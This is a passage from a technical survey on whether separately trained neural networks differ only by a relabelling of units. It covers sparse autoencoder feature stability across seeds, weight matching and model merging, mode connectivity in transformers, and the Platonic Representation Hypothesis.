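| Handwritten digits | 0.955 | 0.571 | 0.319 | 0.999 |
| Clothing | 0.871 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 0.998 |
| Faces | 0.818 | 0.757 | 0.220 | 0.996 |

The method also aligned models of gene activity in lung cells, each trained on different cells from the same tissue. It found the right partner for up to 38% of 10,000 held-out cells, compared with one in 10,000 by guessing. It found the right cell type for about nine in ten.

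The average for faces combines two very different outcomes. Across all settings, alignment succeeded in 28 of 35 attempts, and in the other seven the method matched faces to their mirror images. A left–right flip almost preserves the distribution of faces, so the wrong alignment fits nearly as well as the right one. The absence of an exact symmetry is therefore a weak guarantee of correct alignment in practice, as in the colour experiment. The guarantees also assume that the solver finds the best solution, which it may not.

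These results do not help a learner whose sources each show only red or only blue images. The theorem requires both models to describe the same data distribution, so that distances between observations agree. Red and blue images have no such distances in common, and a few separate latent states do not form a connected surface. The learner has to match labels using the transitions between states and how often each state occurs.

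### Which information fixes rotations and which fixes order

Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, sorts the possible sources of information by the ambiguity they remove. The note is mainly a criticism of a proof that certain models converge to the same representation up to rotation. Its table of remedies applies more widely. It deals with k continuous latent coordinates, and these are the main entries:

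| Information | Does it fix the rotation? | Does it fix the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Paired observations | Between runs, if the pairs span all k directions | No |
| Knowing which coordinates correspond | No | Yes, apart from signs |
| Known values of some coordinates | No | Yes, for coordinates with non-zero values, once the rotation is fixed |
| Coordinates with distributions of different shapes | Yes, apart from order and signs | Between runs, apart from signs |
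| Coordinates with interchangeable distributions | No | No |

If the pairs span only r of the k directions, any rotation or reflection of the remaining k − r directions is still possible. If one direction is missing, only its sign is undetermined.

The "No" for paired observations and order is compatible with the counting method because Li makes a different assumption. In Li's model, each view of the data is x = APz plus noise, where P is an unknown permutation and A can be any matrix with independent columns. Reordering the columns of A cancels any change in P, so no number of pairs can separate A from P. One-hot codes have no such free matrix. Run B's code is Π times run A's code, so shared observations determine Π directly. Even in Li's setting, if A is square and invertible, pairs determine the combined map from one run's features to the other's, which is enough to translate between them.

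Coordinates can be matched without paired examples if their distributions have different shapes. In a synthetic test, Li separated the coordinates of each view by independent component analysis and matched them by the shapes of their distributions. The matching was right every time. When all the distributions had the same shape, the method matched 31% of the coordinates correctly on average, about the one in three expected from guessing.

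## Whether trained networks differ only by a relabelling

The theory so far assumes that each run finds the true states, so two runs differ only by a permutation. Nobody has a list of the true states of a real network, so researchers can only match two runs as well as possible and measure how much they still disagree. They need to measure the disagreement because a matching algorithm always returns a permutation, even when the runs have learned different things. Researchers have done this for the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a network and for the network's own hidden units.

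### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the activity of one layer of a larger one. For an activity vector h it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training brings ĥ close to h, while the function σ keeps most entries of z at zero. In this literature, a "feature" is one entry of z. Its row of the encoder matrix W_enc determines when it responds, and its column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction it adds to ĥ. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as percent signs. Some researchers hoped SAEs would list every feature a model uses.

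An SAE's latents have no inherent order, because applying the same reordering to the rows of W_enc, the entries of b_enc and the columns of W_dec leaves the reconstruction ĥ unchanged. Two SAEs with identical features would therefore usually number them differently.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (January 2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested whether separately trained SAEs differ by more than a relabelling. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed. They then matched the features twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at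 least 0.7.

Two SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, and 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 features. If the seed had changed only the order of the features, they would have shared all of them. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. SAEs with more features shared a smaller fraction of them, and SAEs trained for longer shared a larger fraction. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature it was paired with in the other SAE was almost unrelated.

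Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. But if 0.7 is the threshold for a match, a rotation can be mistaken for a relabelling, because a direction turned by 45 degrees still has a cosine of 0.71 with the original.

#### Single features and the space they span

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one run reappears in the others. Their matching rule is more lenient, because it requires only a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with any feature of the other SAE. They found that 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

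Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features responded to fewer tokens, and often to surface patterns such as fragments of words.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but the subspace they span did. The main directions of the unstable set in one run described the unstable set in another well. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that runs often produce different bases for the same region, which is a change of basis and not a permutation. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly with every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

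This shows that the mechanism can produce instability but, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, not that it produces all of the instability. The unstable features of GPT-2 also fill an effective 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions, and subspaces that large would overlap to some extent anyway.

Agreement between runs also depends on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
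|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps the 64 largest entries) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training doesn't remove the instability of TopK SAEs. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

#### Raising agreement with a weight penalty

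Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. To identify shared features across three seeds, they used a strict rule like Paulo and Belrose's, requiring both cosines to exceed 0.7 in absolute value. They excluded dead features, defined as those whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.1 or less. The penalty raised the shared fraction of live features from under 2% to about 35%.

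In the sparsest setting, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features grew much less than their percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly works by finding a suitable dictionary size, but they did not train a small unpenalised SAE for comparison. The surviving features were more useful for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity to change its output. Among features with a valid automatic explanation, steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%.

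#### Whether matched features do the same thing

Two features can point the same way and still respond to different inputs, so Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of removing them. Li used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors, with five SAEs per setting. He removed a feature from one layer, separately removed its match from another seed's SAE, and measured how each removal changed the network's output. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most 25% of the squared size of the first, so a match whose removal has exactly half the effect just passes.

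| Network, layer and dictionary size | Pairs tested | Both cosines above 0.7 | Same effect when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 2,560 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 2,560 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 2,560 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

Every pair that passed had a cosine above 0.7, but 41%, 21% and 11% of the pairs above 0.7 failed in the three settings. When Li shuffled the matches among trained features, none of the shuffled pairs passed.

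The arithmetic explains why 0.7 is too low for this purpose. At the edited layer, the relative squared difference between what two features contribute is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine of their decoder directions, ρ the cosine of their activation patterns and r the ratio of their strengths. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible value is 1 − (cρ)², which is at most 0.25 only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 differ by at least 0.51, even if they respond to exactly the same inputs. Agreement at the layer isn't quite agreement at the output, but in each setting it predicted the outcome correctly for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs.

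Li also tried replacing the matched feature with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features. This raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 in the first setting and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the last, whereas one might expect many more to pass if the two runs had merely chosen different bases. The result doesn't contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, who studied a language model and compared only directions. Directions from two runs can span the same space while the features respond to different inputs, and then no fixed combination reproduces the effect of a single feature.

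### Swapping hidden units

The ambiguity in a network's own hidden units is exact. Suppose a layer computes a = σ(Wx + b), where σ acts on each entry separately, and the next layer multiplies a by V. For any permutation matrix P,

σ(PWx + Pb) = Pa and (VPᵀ)(Pa) = Va.

Reordering the units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. Each hidden layer can be reordered independently, and a layer of 512 units has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orderings.

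This becomes a problem when someone averages the weights of two networks. The appeal of averaging is that it combines two models into one that costs no more to run. Take a network with two hidden units that computes the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Network B is network A with its units swapped:

| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −2 |
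|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average after swapping B's units back | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 2 |

The plain average outputs zero for every input, although A and B compute the same function. Matching the units first repairs it completely.

### Git Re-Basin and its limits

In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that separately trained networks seem far apart because their units are in different orders. After a suitable reordering, every point on the straight line between the two sets of weights should have a low loss. Researchers usually test this with the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on that line minus the average loss at its ends.

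Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gave the conjecture its best-known support. Its weight-matching method searches for the permutations that bring the two networks' weights closest together. It solves an assignment problem for one layer at a time and repeats, because the order chosen in one layer affects its neighbours. Aligned image classifiers had barriers near zero. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that these barriers shrink with width and grow with depth. The networks must be very wide. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that had to widen a ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, to 32 times its normal width.

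*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) measured how much accuracy weight matching recovers. The networks in each pair differed only in random seed, and the accuracies are averages over three pairs. The last column, calculated from these figures, is the part of the accuracy lost by plain averaging that weight matching restored.

| Data and network | Original models | Plain average | After weight matching | Loss restored |
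|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, plain network | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain network | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 (16 times width) | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 27% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 (twice width) | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 (32 times width) | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 0% |

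Weight matching finds a good permutation but not necessarily the best one, so a better search might restore more.

A successful average does not prove that the units correspond, however. The 2025 paper found that sufficiently wide networks can be averaged without any permutation if the output is rescaled. The 2026 paper uses permutations to separate the networks rather than match their units. It looks for an order in which each network's weights do not respond to the other network's activity, so that the two computations run side by side.

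If the absolute-value networks A and B each have two idle units, B can be reordered so that its working units line up with A's idle ones. Adding the weights then gives |x| + |x|, which is twice the original function, even though no working unit of A has been paired with a working unit of B. On CIFAR-10, this method brought the averaged ResNet-20 to 92.0%, as accurate as the originals.

Reordering units to avoid interference also helps when the two networks have learned from different data. Ito and colleagues trained one classifier on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and another on the other five, reusing the same five outputs. Weight matching gave lower accuracy than a plain average of the weights. Reordering the ResNet-20 units to avoid interference and then adding the weights gave 83.3% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for running both networks and averaging their outputs. Like tagging codes by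 source, this method doesn't require working out which features correspond.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have other symmetries besides permutation. Each layer adds its result to a shared vector called the residual stream. If the scale factors of the normalisation steps are absorbed into neighbouring weights, this vector can be rotated in any way without changing the model's output, provided the weights that read and write it are adjusted to match. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, can also be reordered, and each head's internal coordinates can be changed, without affecting the output.

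Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained small transformers from different seeds and learned the alignment by minimising the loss of the interpolated model. They compared a version restricted to permutations with one that could also rotate the residual stream:

| Model and data | Barrier, plain average | Permutations only | With rotation |
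|---|---|---|---|
| Image model, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Image model, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2, books | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

Permutations removed between 64% and 78% of the barrier, and most of the rest disappeared with rotation.

Larger public models are less forgiving. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, aligned separately trained pairs with identical architectures. Their weight matching includes a rotation computed directly from the weights, and it barely helped:

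| Model | Plain average | Weight matching | Learned alignment of both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large (images) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

The learned method kept the permutations found by weight matching and adjusted only the rotations and other continuous changes of coordinates. Li and Shen also tried letting the permutations change, but none did. Permutations alone were far from enough, though they may still be necessary.

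A barrier of 0.18 means that the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, is about 20% higher at the worst point on the path. ViT-Large's accuracy on ImageNet stayed above 69% along the whole path. The method also worked on Pythia at 6.9 billion parameters, but the barrier between two OLMo models with seven billion parameters was much higher. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialisation and optimisation matter as well as size.

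These results show that two models can share a low-loss path after a suitable change of coordinates, but not that coordinate 17 of one model has a counterpart in the other. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, tested for such counterparts directly by keeping the original coordinates of the residual stream. Many current models use a normalisation called RMSNorm, which lets each coordinate change sign as well as place. Sweeney relabelled a model with known permutations and sign flips, then moved a small fine-tuned add-on to the new coordinates. The add-on kept an accuracy of 94.4% when the move included the sign flips, but fell to 52.3% when it ignored them, no better than the model without the add-on.

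Even signed permutations failed to match separately pretrained models. For pairs such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, a full map from one model's coordinates to the other's predicted held-out activity worse than a constant. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of the coordinates kept the same partner across different sets of prompts.

### Models with a shared starting point

By contrast, Sweeney found that 96.2% to 100% of coordinates kept their places in families of models fine-tuned from the same base, such as Qwen2.5 and its descendants for mathematics and instruction following. Within such a family, an index copied from one model to another is usually correct.

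Runs fine-tuned from the same base model start with the same labelling. If fine-tuning changes the input weights of the absolute-value network from (1, −1) to (1.1, −0.9) in one run and (0.9, −1.1) in another, their average is (1, −1), so the averaged network still computes the absolute value. Fine-tuning is unlikely to swap the two units, because both weights would have to pass through zero and the network would temporarily lose the function.

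This is why many methods for merging models skip the matching step. Model soups average the weights of several fine-tuned models. Task arithmetic subtracts the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model and adds the difference to another model's weights. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) notes that such methods largely assume a shared backbone or at least compatible weights.

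A shared start removes the labelling problem, but the average may still be poor because two tasks may require conflicting changes to the same unit. Keeping a known labelling is also better than recovering it later. In one of Sweeney's tests, the map known at the start of fine-tuning was still right for every coordinate after 1,500 steps, while matching the final models directly recovered 60.3% of them.

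### The convergence hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models become more alike as they grow more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data. This claim, called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, seems to conflict with the disagreement between networks described above. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the proposed endpoint of this convergence as a shared statistical model of reality.

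Researchers compare two models by giving both the same inputs, or giving one an image and the other its caption, and checking whether both place the same inputs close together. They calculate this from the inner products between the features of every pair of inputs, which no permutation or rotation changes. Two models can therefore match perfectly even if their labels are arbitrary and no unit has the same index in both. But a match gives little support to the idea that only the labels differ. If two models of equal width have identical inner products, their features are related by a rotation or reflection, and only a tiny fraction of such transformations are permutations. Agreement about neighbours is weaker evidence still, because distances can change a good deal without changing which inputs are closest.

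Researchers dispute how far models converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models holds only for the nearest-neighbour measure. The "Aristotelian" revision of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis corrected the scores for the similarity that randomly paired inputs would produce. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), inputs increasingly have the same neighbours across models, but the distances between inputs don't match in the same way.

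In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction may be too strong. The correction compares the best score over all pairs of layers with its chance level, which can rise as the model grows. When they compared fixed layers instead, the overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

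Some similarity between networks doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a high score can reflect a shared architecture. By contrast, when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable across seeds. The stable features they found in the trained GPT-2 must therefore depend on something it learned.

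### How much a permutation explains

How much a permutation explains varies across these cases. It explained all the damage from averaging two small digit classifiers, but none of it for the widest ResNet-20. For SAEs, it explains the order of the features that two runs share, which are 30% to 42% of all features by Paulo and Belrose's rule. It explains almost nothing about the coordinates of separately pretrained language models.

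Theory and practice disagree less than they seem to, because these networks don't meet the theorems' conditions. The uniqueness results for hidden Markov models require a fixed number of states and linearly independent emissions. An SAE's designer chooses the number of features, and 16,384 directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions cannot be linearly independent. The theorems also describe the best possible fit, while training can stop at one of many local optima, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain the disagreement between seeds. A decoder with one output per latent state is much closer to the setting the theorems describe. In the combination-lock experiment, where the true states were known, the decoders' errors were mismatched labels and merged states.

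Anyone who combines features from two real networks should therefore match them first, then measure the differences that remain. If one network has a feature that the other lacks, the combined model has to keep both sets of features.
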